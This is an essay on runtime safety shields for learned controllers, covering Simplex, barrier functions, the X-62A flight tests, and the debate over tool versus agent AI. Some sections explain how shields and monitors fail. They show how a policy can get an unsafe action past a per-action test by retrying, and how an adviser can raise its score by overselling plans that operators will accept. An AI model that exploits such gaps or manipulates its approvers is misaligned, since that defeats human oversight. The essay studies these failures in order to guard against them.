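In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, the policy proposes an action and a monitor predicts the state that would follow. If the backup controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, the action goes through. Otherwise, the backup's action replaces it.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used this design to keep a simulated pendulum within 1 radian of upright. At each step, the monitor simulated the proposed action for 0.05 seconds, then the backup controller for up to five seconds. If the pendulum passed the limit at any point in this simulation, the backup took over.

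Simulating the backup at every step takes computing time, so engineers sometimes work out the safe states beforehand. For a simulated spacecraft docking with another, Hamilton and colleagues defined them by a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance, or roughly 0.4 at 100 metres. A formula like this is quick to check, but finding one that isn't too cautious is hard.

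In the room, the backup can be full cooling, which works from any temperature up to 27 °C. The first proposal of 0.1 would take the room to 26.85 °C, so Simplex lets it through. The second would take it to 27.7 °C, so the backup takes over and cools the room to 26.35 °C. After that, the cooling keeps jumping between 10% and 100%. Simplex intervenes as late as it safely can, which leaves the policy a lot of freedom but makes the interventions abrupt.

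### Working backwards from written rules

Engineers can also generate a shield automatically from rules written in formal logic. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) cites a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues for this approach, called shielding, which stops a robot from taking particular actions.

Suppose the room's cooling can only be on or off, and once it stops it must stay off for at least two steps to protect the compressor. The software starts by marking every state above 27 °C as bad. It then also marks as bad any state in which every permitted action could lead to a bad state. For example, if the cooling has been off for one step and the room is at 26.5 °C, the only permitted action is to leave it off, so the room will reach 27.5 °C. The software repeats this until it finds no more states to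 mark.

The finished shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. It won't let the cooling stop at 25.5 °C, even though the room would reach only 26.5 °C a step later. It allows the stop at 25 °C because the room will be at exactly 27 °C when the cooling can start again. If the amount of heat varies, the software assumes the worst amount in the model at each step.

The shield can correct the policy's choice or give the policy a list of permitted actions, which Hamilton and colleagues call preemptive shielding. This design handles rules about timing and sequence well, such as the two-hour limit on switching Luo and colleagues' chillers. But the software must work through every state in the model. A plant with 50 sensors has far too many, so engineers must group states together, and the guarantee then depends on whether the grouping omits anything important.

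### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function measures how far the plant is from its limit. For the room, the margin is

h = 27 − T

and it is positive when the room is safe (the barrier certificates described earlier use the opposite sign). The shield enforces a rule about how quickly the margin may shrink. Suppose the rule is that it may at most halve in one step:

27 − T_next ≥ ½ × (27 − T)

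Substituting the equation for the room gives

u ≥ (T − 25) / 3

At each step, the shield computes which actions satisfy the rule and picks the one closest to the proposed action. At 26 °C the cooling must be at least 1/3, so the shield raises the proposed 0.1 to 1/3. The room warms to 26.5 °C instead of 26.85 °C. At 26.5 °C the minimum rises to 1/2, and at the 27 °C limit it is 2/3, which exactly cancels the heat. The room therefore approaches 27 °C gradually and never exceeds it, without the jumps that Simplex produces.

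For a plant that changes continuously, the rule limits the margin's rate of change:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* is zero. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. If there are several controls, the shield usually finds the closest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

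The guarantee assumes that the thermometer is right. Suppose it reads 0.5 °C low and shows 26 °C when the room is really at 26.5 °C:

| Step | Temperature shown (°C) | Cooling the shield requires | True temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0.33 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 26.5 | 0.50 | 27 |
| 2 | 26.75 | 0.58 | 27.25 |
| 3 | 26.875 | 0.63 | 27.375 |

The room is at its limit after one step and 0.25 °C over it after two. The shield follows its rule throughout, and its records would not show the breach. In this case the overshoot never exceeds the sensor's error, so an engineer who knew the error could reach 0.5 °C could set the shield's limit to 26.5 °C.

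The guarantee also assumes that the equipment is strong enough. If a crowd adds 1.6 °C of heat per step instead of 1 °C, the room warms by 0.1 °C per step even at full cooling, so at 27 °C no action can prevent a breach. A shield whose model included the extra heat would cool harder from the start, but it could no longer satisfy its rule once the room passed 26.8 °C. A shield whose model omitted the extra heat would still set the cooling effort to 1/3 at 26 °C, and the room would reach 27.1 °C one step later.

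### Checking a whole plan

A rule about the next step can fail if the plant responds slowly. Suppose the room's valve can change the cooling effort by at most 0.2 per step and is closed when the room is at 25 °C. The barrier rule allows the valve to stay closed, because the margin falls from 2 to 1. One step later the rule requires a cooling effort of 1/3, but the valve can only reach 0.2. Even if the valve keeps opening as fast as it can, the room peaks at 27.2 °C.

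A predictive safety filter avoids this by looking for a complete plan. The plan must begin as close as possible to the proposed action, respect every limit along the way, and end in a state that a known controller can hold safely. The filter carries out only the first action and makes a new plan at the next step. If it fails to find one, it can continue with the rest of the old plan. In the slow-valve example, the filter intervenes early, so it only needs to raise the first action from 0 to about 0.033 for the room to peak at exactly 27 °C.

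However, the plan depends on the model at every step, so errors can build up. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an optimiser also tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Engineers can allow for known errors by tightening the limits at later steps of the plan, but this again requires a bound on how wrong the model can be.

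### Shields in flight

The most prominent learned controllers with this kind of protection flew on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reported that AI agents had flown the aircraft against simulated opponents with a safety pilot on board. The flights revealed some differences from the simulations but no major problems. Later flights included dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

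According to The Air Current, a trade publication, the aircraft's system of "safety trips", which monitors more than 200 limits, dates from the late 1990s and did not change when the Air Force added machine learning. This is the Simplex idea in practice, with the learned part changing quickly while the protective layer stays fixed. The safety pilots could also disengage the AI independently. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights. That is good evidence about how the agents behaved in those fights, but weaker evidence that the override works in time, because the pilots never needed it.

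*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights of the same aircraft in September 2024 with a more advanced shield, called Guardrails. To test the shield, a human pilot deliberately tried to fly through altitude limits, cross a geofence (a boundary in the air) and pull more than the permitted g-force.

Guardrails combines a barrier function with the look-ahead of a predictive filter. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the two sets of commands:

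command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

If β were 2, for example, the backup would have 14% of the control at a margin of 1, 67% at 0.2 and 100% at zero. The pilot's share of control therefore shrinks gradually as the margin narrows, and grows again when the pilot steers away from the limit.

Singletary and colleagues report that the system passed all 14 test points. In one, it banked the aircraft to 75 degrees beside the geofence. A level turn at that angle needs about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. But in several tests the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped only the g-force command, because its model of the aircraft uses simpler actuators than the real ones, and in that model the actual force never overshoots the command.

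Some tests also involved rapid losses of speed. Guardrails had no limit on speed to enforce, and its model treated airspeed as outside its control. A shield can therefore enforce every limit it was given and still let the plant approach a danger that those limits don't cover.

These flights are strong evidence that a shield based on a simplified model can control a real jet, though 14 tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. The proof holds whether a person or a network proposes the commands, as long as small changes in the aircraft's state don't cause sudden jumps in the proposed commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) comes closer to the case of a learned controller. Its barrier filter supervised a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

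In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train networks to inspect a spacecraft. They demonstrated the networks on drones, with a shield that enforced limits on position and velocity.

### A backup computed beforehand

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, tested a shield whose backup came with a mathematical certificate. Their policies chose how hard to push and also how long to wait before the next decision, because fewer decisions mean less communication with the machine. Waiting is risky when the machine is unstable, so the shield predicted a critical quantity, such as the angle of a pendulum, at the end of the wait τ:

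predicted angle = angle + τ × angular speed + ½τ² × angular acceleration

If the prediction passed a threshold, a backup took over at the shortest waiting time. This backup was a standard linear controller computed before training began. The team set the threshold below the angle at which the backup would need more force than the motor could supply. For the pendulum, the gap was only 1.9 degrees.

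In simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone moving in two dimensions, the policies waited on average 1.91, 1.45 and 3.51 times as long between actions as a classical method that also varied its timing. A controller that waited equally long every time lost control of all three, usually within a few seconds. The policies did better because they acted often in difficult states and waited when the machine was nearly steady.

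The team also replaced the shield with penalties during training, using the same safety threshold. The resulting policies had violation rates of up to 35%. A penalty lowers violations on average, whereas the shield checks each action before it takes effect.

The certificate covers only the area around a known balance point, where a linear model is accurate. For a more realistic drone with 12 state variables, the backup failed the mathematical check at the chosen timing. The learned policy still flew the drone without any overrides, but that is a test result, not a guarantee. Haroon and colleagues ran all of these experiments in simulation.

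### When the guarantee doesn't depend on the policy

A shield is attractive because engineers could replace the policy without repeating the safety argument. In the theoretical preprint *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible. They call an action viable if it keeps the plant within its limits and leaves the backup able to take over afterwards.

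The main condition is that the shield's set of permitted actions must contain no unviable action. It isn't enough for each action to be probably viable individually, because a policy might always pick the one unviable action in the set, whether by accident or because training rewarded it. The risk to control is therefore the probability that the set contains any unviable action. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit on unviable actions that holds for every policy.

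Keeping the plant safe over time takes two further conditions. The policy must have no way to reach the actuators except through the shield. This rules out a shortcut that skips the check when the policy reports high confidence, since a policy could report high confidence every time. The backup also needs its own safety argument, made at design time, with a known probability η of being wrong. Under these conditions,

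probability of a breach ≤ η + the sum over all steps of the probability that the permitted set contains a bad action

The bound holds even if somebody swaps the policy mid-run or designs it to cause harm. But it isn't always small. If the permitted set has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each five-minute decision, those chances add up to about 10.5% over a year. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the plant's state with a range that is valid for the whole period, then computing the permitted set from that range by a fixed rule. The probability that the range is ever wrong counts only once, and the fixed rule adds no risk.

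For example, suppose the room's thermometer shows 26 °C and is always within 0.5 °C of the true temperature. The room could then be as warm as 26.5 °C, where the barrier rule requires a cooling effort of 1/2. If the shield permits only efforts of at least 1/2, those efforts are safe at every temperature in the range, including the one that caused the breach earlier.

With many sensors, the ranges have to be right for all the quantities at once. If 13 quantities each have an independent 95% range, the chance that all 13 are right is 51%. To guarantee 95% for all 13 together, each range must be almost one and a half times as wide.

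Simplex, barrier functions and logical shields all meet the main condition if the shield receives the exact state and the model is correct. The theorem does not provide a way to find the viable actions or to prove that the backup works. Under the theorem, the safety argument does not depend on the policy, but it still depends on the plant model, the sensors and the backup. Those parts change more slowly than a policy retrained every night, but wear or sensor drift can invalidate the argument without any change to the software.

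### Why retries defeat a test of single actions

Many systems don't compute a permitted set. They test one proposal at a time, and if it fails, the policy proposes another. Suppose the test wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the policy makes ten unsafe proposals in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that the test accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

After 50 proposals it is 92%. The policy only has to keep making proposals until one passes, as many planners normally do, even if it isn't designed to defeat the test.

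The probability of an error in ten tries depends on how the errors are related. If the test makes the same mistake about every proposal, the probability stays at 5%. At the other extreme, if no two of the errors can happen together, it rises to 50%. A designer who hasn't established which case applies can't assume that a 5% error rate per proposal means a 5% error rate per decision.

Luo and colleagues' chiller controller, which checked up to 100,000 candidate actions per decision, may have had a related problem. The 40% calculation doesn't apply here, because the controller used the same networks and sensor readings for every candidate, so the errors were far from independent. But an action that passes only because the networks underestimate how warm the water will get may also use little energy. The controller would then tend to choose that action, because it looks for the lowest energy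 use.

A permitted set avoids the problem because it is fixed before the policy proposes anything. In the room, a proposal of 0.1 fails at 26 °C no matter how many times the policy repeats it.

### States that the sensors can't tell apart

Even a perfect rule can't make up for missing information. Suppose a cooling effort of 0.4 is enough when the room is empty but too little when it is full, and the sensors give the same readings in both cases. The shield then has to treat both cases alike, so it will either allow 0.4 and cool the room too little when it is full, or refuse 0.4 and waste energy when it is empty.

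Wan and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α bounds the probability that the permitted set contains a bad action in the dangerous case, and β bounds the probability that the shield refuses the useful action in the safe case. The distance δ measures how much the readings differ between the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With identical readings, a shield that permits a bad action at most 1% of the time in the dangerous case must refuse the useful action at least 99% of the time in the safe case. If better sensors raise δ to 0.6, it may need to refuse only 39% of the time.

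A plant with poor sensors can still be safe despite this result. Engineers may be able to prove beforehand that the dangerous case never arises, for example because a turnstile limits how many people can enter. The shield can also permit only actions that are safe in both cases, or switch to the backup if there are none. None of these methods distinguishes the two cases during operation, so they require more caution than the true state does.

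### Checking a certificate during operation

A certificate proved before use covers a whole region of states, including many the plant will never visit. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead check the certificate during operation, and only in the region the plant could soon reach.

Their monitor observes the state at regular intervals and computes a region containing every state the plant could reach within a short time. A verifier then checks whether the barrier conditions hold throughout that region. If they don't, the monitor gives a warning and can trigger a fail-safe. Suppose the monitor observes a vehicle every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle takes 2 seconds to stop. Each check then has to cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds, so that the warning leaves enough time to stop.

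Checking only the states near the system's path can take far less computing than checking the whole space. With 100 grid points along each of six dimensions, the whole space has 10¹² points, while a path about as long as one side of the grid has about 100. The real monitor checks a region around the path, so the reduction is smaller. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, Henzinger and colleagues found that the monitor could detect faulty certificates with little extra computing.

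The monitor needs a reliable bound on how far the plant can move, but it doesn't need access to the policy. Monitoring lacks one of the main benefits of a proof made in advance, which is knowing before use that the certificate holds throughout the region. An operator with a monitor may learn during operation that the certificate fails just ahead, and the fail-safe then has to work from wherever the plant is.

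### Needless interventions

A shield often intervenes when nothing would have gone wrong. At 26 °C, the barrier rule raised the cooling from 0.1 to 1/3. But if the policy was going to switch to full cooling at the next step, the room would have peaked at 26.85 °C without the intervention, making it unnecessary. Nothing guarantees that the policy will do this, so the shield has to restrict good policies as much as bad ones. Badly written limits also cause unnecessary interventions. Luo and colleagues found that their constraints ruled out actions that the old controller took routinely.

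Reducing one drawback of a shield can worsen another. Guardrails began to intervene well before the aircraft reached its altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the floor, but they chose to leave the pilot more authority.

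A shield's interventions reduce the savings that justified installing an energy-saving controller. Allowing for the room's thermometer error raised the minimum cooling at 26 °C from 1/3 to 1/2, a 50% increase that applies even when the thermometer is exactly right. Measuring the thermometer's error more accurately may therefore save more energy than improving the policy.

### Policies that come to rely on the shield

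Engineers can also leave the shield on during training, so that the learner does no damage while it experiments. But a learner that never experiences the results of its unsafe actions may not learn to avoid them. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 policies with and without shields, and then running the finished policies both ways. These are some of their results for policies trained with a Simplex shield, with ten policies in each row:

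| Task | How the shield found safe states | Penalty for triggering the shield | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Simulating the backup | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | Simulating the backup | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Simulating the backup | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 2D | Speed-limit formula | No | 85% | 83% |
| Docking in 2D | Speed-limit formula | Yes | 88% | 89% |
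| Docking in 3D | Simulating the backup | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the worst case, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the researchers switched the shield off. Dependence on the shield was not inevitable. It varied a lot between policies trained in the same way from different random starting weights, and a penalty for triggering the shield made it less likely.

The success rates can also hide dependence on the shield, because success requires docking gently but not obeying the speed limit on the way. The policies trained with the formula and no penalty docked almost as often without the shield as with it, but without it they broke the limits in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. The policies trained with both the formula and the penalty broke them in about one step out of 700 without the shield.

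Training without a shield but with a penalty for each violation was among the best methods throughout the study. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward usually matters more than safe experimentation, and they recommend combining a shield with a penalty if training itself must be safe. The experiments used small networks and three simulated tasks, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

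Haroon and colleagues found a clearer benefit from shielded training. Policies trained without the shield had average waiting times 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter and kept the machines less steady. The study's reward included a large penalty for each override, which may explain why some of its policies learned to avoid overrides altogether.

The two studies differ on which learning methods suit a shield. Hamilton and colleagues saw more benefit with an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's actions. In Haroon and colleagues' pendulum task, the same algorithm either acted as often as possible or kept triggering the shield, and methods that reuse old experience did much better. The studies used different tasks and rewards, so neither result settles the question.

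A policy's dependence on its shield doesn't weaken the guarantee while the shield is working, but it removes a second layer of protection. If a fault disables the shield, a policy that has learned to rely on it may be more dangerous than one that never had it. An inspector can check for this before deployment by running the policy in simulation with the shield off and counting violations as well as successes.

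## Does inspection before use apply to controllers at all?

The argument that narrow AI is safer relies on people examining a system's output before anyone acts on it. Two well-known defenders of that idea were writing about advanced AI in general, not about controllers for chillers or plasmas, so their exact claims matter.

### The case for systems that propose

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised the institute, a charity that studied the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely results and other actions that scored well, and the user decides what to do. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one,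 but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

Karnofsky gives two main reasons for thinking that tools are safer. The first is that a tool has no goal that misleading the user would serve, though it may misunderstand a question. The second is that people can examine its reasoning and predictions, and experiment, before they give any system the power to act. The first reason concerns deception by very intelligent systems, which isn't the main worry with a cooling controller, but the second applies to controllers directly.

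Karnofsky also describes how a tool might gain some autonomy. People would review its proposals for collecting more data, then drop particular steps of the review once those steps were clearly working as intended. Google extended its cooling system's authority in a similar way, although Karnofsky was discussing data collection, not running machines.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that advanced AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks instead of one general agent. In his proposal, a product stays stable while people use it, and a separate process builds the next version from the pooled experience of many copies. He writes that such products "lend themselves to extensive pre-deployment testing and validation".

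Drexler describes an engineering design system that turns a client's wishes into a specification, generates candidate designs, simulates and scores them, and explains the results. NASA's bracket fits this description well. But Drexler wants people to monitor systems after deployment as well as inspect them before use, and he warns that even effective human oversight cannot prevent enormous problems if people ask for the wrong things. He adds that reinforcement learning could still drive harmful behaviour on a large scale.

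Drexler also addresses a weakness in relying on people to judge proposals, since an adviser can learn to please them. Suppose one cooling plan would save 10% but operators accept plans like it only half the time, and another would save 7% and they accept it 90% of the time. An adviser scored on actual savings averages 5% for the first plan and 6.3% for the second. It scores better by offering what operators will accept, and better still by overselling it. Drexler would score each plan on what it would save if accepted. The first plan then scores higher, 10% to 7%, and persuading operators doesn't raise the score.

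Where speed is critical, as in controlling vehicles or launching defensive missiles, he expects competition to favour handing "tactical" decisions to AI while people keep the strategic ones. Most of what a plasma or robot controller does is tactical in this sense, so his argument supports testing such a controller before use, but not reviewing its individual actions.

### Do systems that act displace systems that advise?

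The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to the case for tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues that a person who has to approve each action is slow and expensive, so organisations that let their systems act will outcompete those that don't. He also argues that a system that chooses its own actions can gather the data it most needs, so it should become more capable than one that only advises. If he is right, organisations will eventually stop reviewing each proposal, however safe that practice may be.

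Google's cooling system supports the economic argument because of the number of recommendations it made. Five minutes is long enough to consider one recommendation, but there were so many that the operators asked to stop carrying them out by hand. Gamble and Gao also expected to save more energy by widening the system's operating limits as the technology matured, which fits Gwern's prediction. They report that some of the system's methods surprised the operators, one of whom was amazed that it had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal. A person vetting each action might have rejected that one as a mistake.

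The evidence that the system worked better when it acted directly instead of advising is weaker, because Google's savings figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. Google stopped requiring approval for each action because it was more convenient, but kept the operating limits, the human override and the rule-based backup. This was one company's choice about its own buildings, so it doesn't show that a rival with an advisory system would have lost business.

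Luo and colleagues' chiller trial is better evidence for the argument about learning, because their networks learned the effect of the condenser pumps only from data the learned controller generated. However, technicians could have produced similar data by varying the pumps on a schedule, so the software didn't have to choose the varied actions that this learning requires.

Competition can also favour caution. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which seemed accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of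 cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in the test data. A hospital that waited would have been better off than one that rushed. These examples involve decisions about people, so they are only indirect evidence about machinery.

Gwern's prediction has so far held for the individual actions of Google's cooling plants. When nobody approves those actions, people have to judge the controller itself or the equipment around it.

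### Can anyone inspect behaviour that hasn't happened?

A sceptic can argue that people need to judge a course of action, which doesn't exist until the controller runs. An advance list of actions would be little help with the plasma policies of Degrave and colleagues. In a 200-millisecond test, such a policy sends 2,000 sets of 19 voltages, which would take a person more than ten hours to read at one voltage per second. Nobody could write the list beforehand anyway, because each set depends on how the plasma responded to the previous one.

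This objection would also rule out stress analysis. The stress in a bracket when a parachute opens doesn't exist at the time of inspection either, but an analyst predicts it. Bak and Tran likewise predicted near collisions without flying any aircraft. A fixed policy and an accurate plant model together determine what will happen under each possible disturbance.

Feedback can even make the future easier to predict. Suppose two rooms differ by 1 °C, and each has a controller that shrinks the error to a fifth of its size at every step. After three steps the rooms differ by less than 0.01 °C, so an inspector doesn't need to know a room's exact starting temperature. If the controller instead multiplies the error by 1.4 at every step, the rooms differ by 29 °C after ten steps, assuming nothing else intervenes. So a good controller is more predictable than a bad one, and the hard part is showing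 which kind it will be on the real plant.

The sceptic is right when the model leaves out something important. Drexler's example is a child running after a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a system that has learned only from roads may not model it adequately. An inspector who simulates the same roads will not discover the gap. The objection is strongest for machines that work in surroundings nobody has fully described, and weak for a plant with a few well-understood parts.

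### What does freezing the weights secure?

The opposing argument is that a frozen policy is as fixed as a bracket. Inspectors can test the file, approve it and confirm that the machine is running the approved copy. This fits Drexler's picture of stable products that are separate from the process that develops them.

A frozen policy is easier to inspect than a bracket in one respect, because every copy of the file is identical. Copies of a bracket vary, and NASA's machined and printed versions failed at different loads. If ten robots run the same policy for a day in independent conditions, they provide ten days of evidence about it. After a failure, engineers can also feed the recorded readings back into the same network repeatedly. But all ten robots share any fault in the policy, so one unusual situation could make the whole fleet fail.

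The plant can change even when the policy is frozen, so an approval has to state the plant it applies to. The same limit applies to equipment other than learned controllers. For example, a bracket approved for a 1.35 kg instrument is no longer approved if someone mounts a heavier one. But a slow change in a cooling plant may be harder to notice than a change in weight.

Engineers can partly address this problem by attaching a measurable expiry condition to the approval. The simple rule of pushing back with 0.8 times the error settles as long as one unit of push moves the plant by less than 2.5 units. A technician could measure that response monthly with a small test push and withdraw the approval if it exceeded 2. For a neural policy, nobody may know which quantities to measure, or how far each can drift before the policy fails. Freezing a controller keeps evidence about it relevant for longer,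 but engineers still have to gather that evidence.

### Inspecting the shield and the backup instead

Engineers can also leave the policy unexamined and inspect the parts that limit it. For a room that must stay below 27 °C, the shield's whole rule was one inequality, u ≥ (T − 25)/3. A person can check that by hand, however large the policy network is. The guarantee still depends on the plant model, the sensors and a working backup, but inspectors can examine each of these directly.

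If it is impossible to inspect behaviour that hasn't happened, as the sceptic claims, then it is also impossible to inspect a backup controller, which acts over time in response to states that haven't occurred yet. But operators who trust a backup because they can read its rules, or because it has run the building for twenty years, already accept that people can judge some controllers in advance. The backup is easier to judge because it is simple and has a record.

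However, a shield doesn't show that the policy performs well. A chiller controller can pass every safety check and still waste energy all year. Inspecting the shield can justify switching the policy on for a trial, but buyers still need to measure how well the policy performs.

### A bridge and an airliner that failed

Another response is that the contrast between finished designs and controllers is exaggerated. People also judge static designs by predicting how they will behave, and those predictions can be wrong. Controllers that engineers write by hand fail too.

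The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed in the wind that November. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff reported on the cause to the federal government in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941). They concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers usually considered (quoted in Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, they named excessive flexibility as the main cause, and also found that the deck had acted like an aerofoil and that engineers understood little about aerodynamic forces.

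According to a 1991 article by Billah and Scanlan, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed because the deck's twisting changed the forces of the air on it, and those forces drove further twisting. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* cites the article as an important source and reports that later authors have rejected the common textbook explanation, resonance, in which the wind pushed in time with the bridge's natural rhythm. The bridge had no controller, but it formed a closed loop with the wind and failed in a way that an analysis of steady loads could not reveal.

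The Boeing 737 MAX failed because of a rule that engineers had written. Its MCAS software relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of how pilots would respond had not included the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS, so they left out the other alarms the fault would cause. An inspector could read the rule but would also have had to examine how the sensor, aircraft and crew would interact.

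These two cases show that neither a fixed shape nor a readable rule is enough to make inspection reliable. They don't show how often inspection fails, since both are famous for failing. They also don't show that a neural policy is as easy to correct as MCAS. Boeing's engineers could identify the faulty logic in MCAS and change it, so it now compares two sensors and acts only once per event. An engineer who finds a fault in a network usually has to retrain it, and the new version may behave differently in situations unrelated to the fault.

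### Assuring the whole system

If bridges, flight software and policies can all fail through their interaction with other things, it may make sense to inspect the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for this in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They say engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, which isn't true of learned components. They would therefore treat each learned component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check or guard its output during operation.

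They also hold that testing is not enough. Developers should be able to explain how the system works and how it could fail, and give reasons to believe that it meets its critical requirements, in a structured argument called an assurance case. This approach suits a system with a specific purpose, because people can identify the harm it could do and work out how dependable each part has to be. The design should provide several layers of defence, so that no single failure causes an accident.

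Adding a backup can make the problem manageable. Suppose a data centre's owner will tolerate one dangerous overheating in ten years. If the policy had to meet that target alone, the rule of three would require about 30 years of operation without a failure. With a backup that prevents 99 out of every 100 overheatings the policy would cause, the policy can fail ten times a year and still meet the target. About 110 days without a failure are enough to show that it fails no more often than that. To show that the backup misses no more than one case in 100, engineers need about 300 successful takeovers in a row, which they can stage.

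The calculation assumes that nothing disables both layers at once. If half of the policy's failures come from a faulty thermometer that the backup also relies on, there will be about five dangerous overheatings a year instead of one in ten years. A reviewer who tested the policy and the backup separately could have approved both, while a reviewer of the whole system would look for the shared thermometer and could ask for a second one.

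Bloomfield and Rushby's two-page position paper argues for the method but does not test it. It also calls the alignment of opaque AI systems (making them pursue the right goals) an intractable problem, which is a stronger claim than controllers require. Improving a policy is compatible with guarding it, and where no guard can act in time, the quality of the policy may provide most of the protection.

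### Cooling, buildings, plasmas and robots compared

Whether a guard can do its job depends on the plant. The table describes typical cases:

| | Cooling plants | Building climate | Fusion plasmas | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Minutes | Often an hour or more, and mostly discomfort | Milliseconds | A fraction of a second |
| Limits on authority | Mostly setpoints and on-off commands, which the plant's own controls can refuse | Setpoints or valve positions, often with limits on movement | Direct control of coil voltages | Nearly direct control of the joints |
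| Quality of the plant model | Fair for the next 15 minutes | Often poor, since buildings and their occupants vary | Good for magnetic forces, weaker for heat and current inside the plasma | Good for the body, weaker for contact and surroundings |
| Observability of danger | Good if the thermometers are right | Good for temperature, often poor for occupancy | Partial, because software has to infer the plasma's outline | Good for the joints, weaker for people and obstacles |
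| Dependable backup | The old rule-based program | The old controls | A conventional controller, which may be unable to rescue a drifting plasma | A safe stop for a fixed arm, but often none for a walking robot |

Inspecting the shield and backup works best for cooling plants, because the software has limited authority and the old program can usually take over before anything overheats. The old program took over when Luo and colleagues' filters rejected every candidate action. The sensors are the weak point, because the policy, the shield and the backup may all share them.

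Hotels and offices have similar backups, but the main uncertainty there is whether the policy will keep people comfortable and save energy. A shield can't resolve that, and the available models are often too poor to predict it. The sceptic is therefore largely right that people have to see the controller in operation. But poor control usually just makes rooms too warm, so a short trial that staff can stop is a reasonable substitute for a confident judgement before use. The exception is places such as hospitals, where overheating could injure someone.

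The argument from frozen weights is strongest for plasmas. A person can't intervene within milliseconds, and a backup may act too late. But the vessel and coils change little between experiments, and the policy runs for a short, planned period. Engineers can then study the recording before deciding whether to run the same file again. Approval should cover only the planned conditions, since Xing and colleagues' frozen policy lost accuracy when operators reduced the plasma current.

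Plasma control also gives the best support for the view that people hold learned controllers to an unfair standard. On the same device, more than a third of the discharges under conventional control ended in disruptions. A rule that rejected every controller without a guarantee against disruption would reject the conventional one too. The fair standard is whether the learned policy does better than the conventional controller, and a handful of short tests can't show that yet.

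Robots are the hardest case because their surroundings change and they may endanger people nearby. A robot running a frozen policy can enter a room unlike any in its tests. A shield has to detect people before it can protect them, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may itself need AI. Inspectors then have a second network to judge, and it may miss the same person the first network missed.

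Some robots avoid most of these difficulties. A factory arm behind a fence can have a light beam across the entrance and a switch that stops the arm when someone breaks the beam. An inspector can test that switch without knowing anything about the policy. A humanoid carrying a box downstairs can't be made safe with a switch like this, because cutting its power would make it fall.
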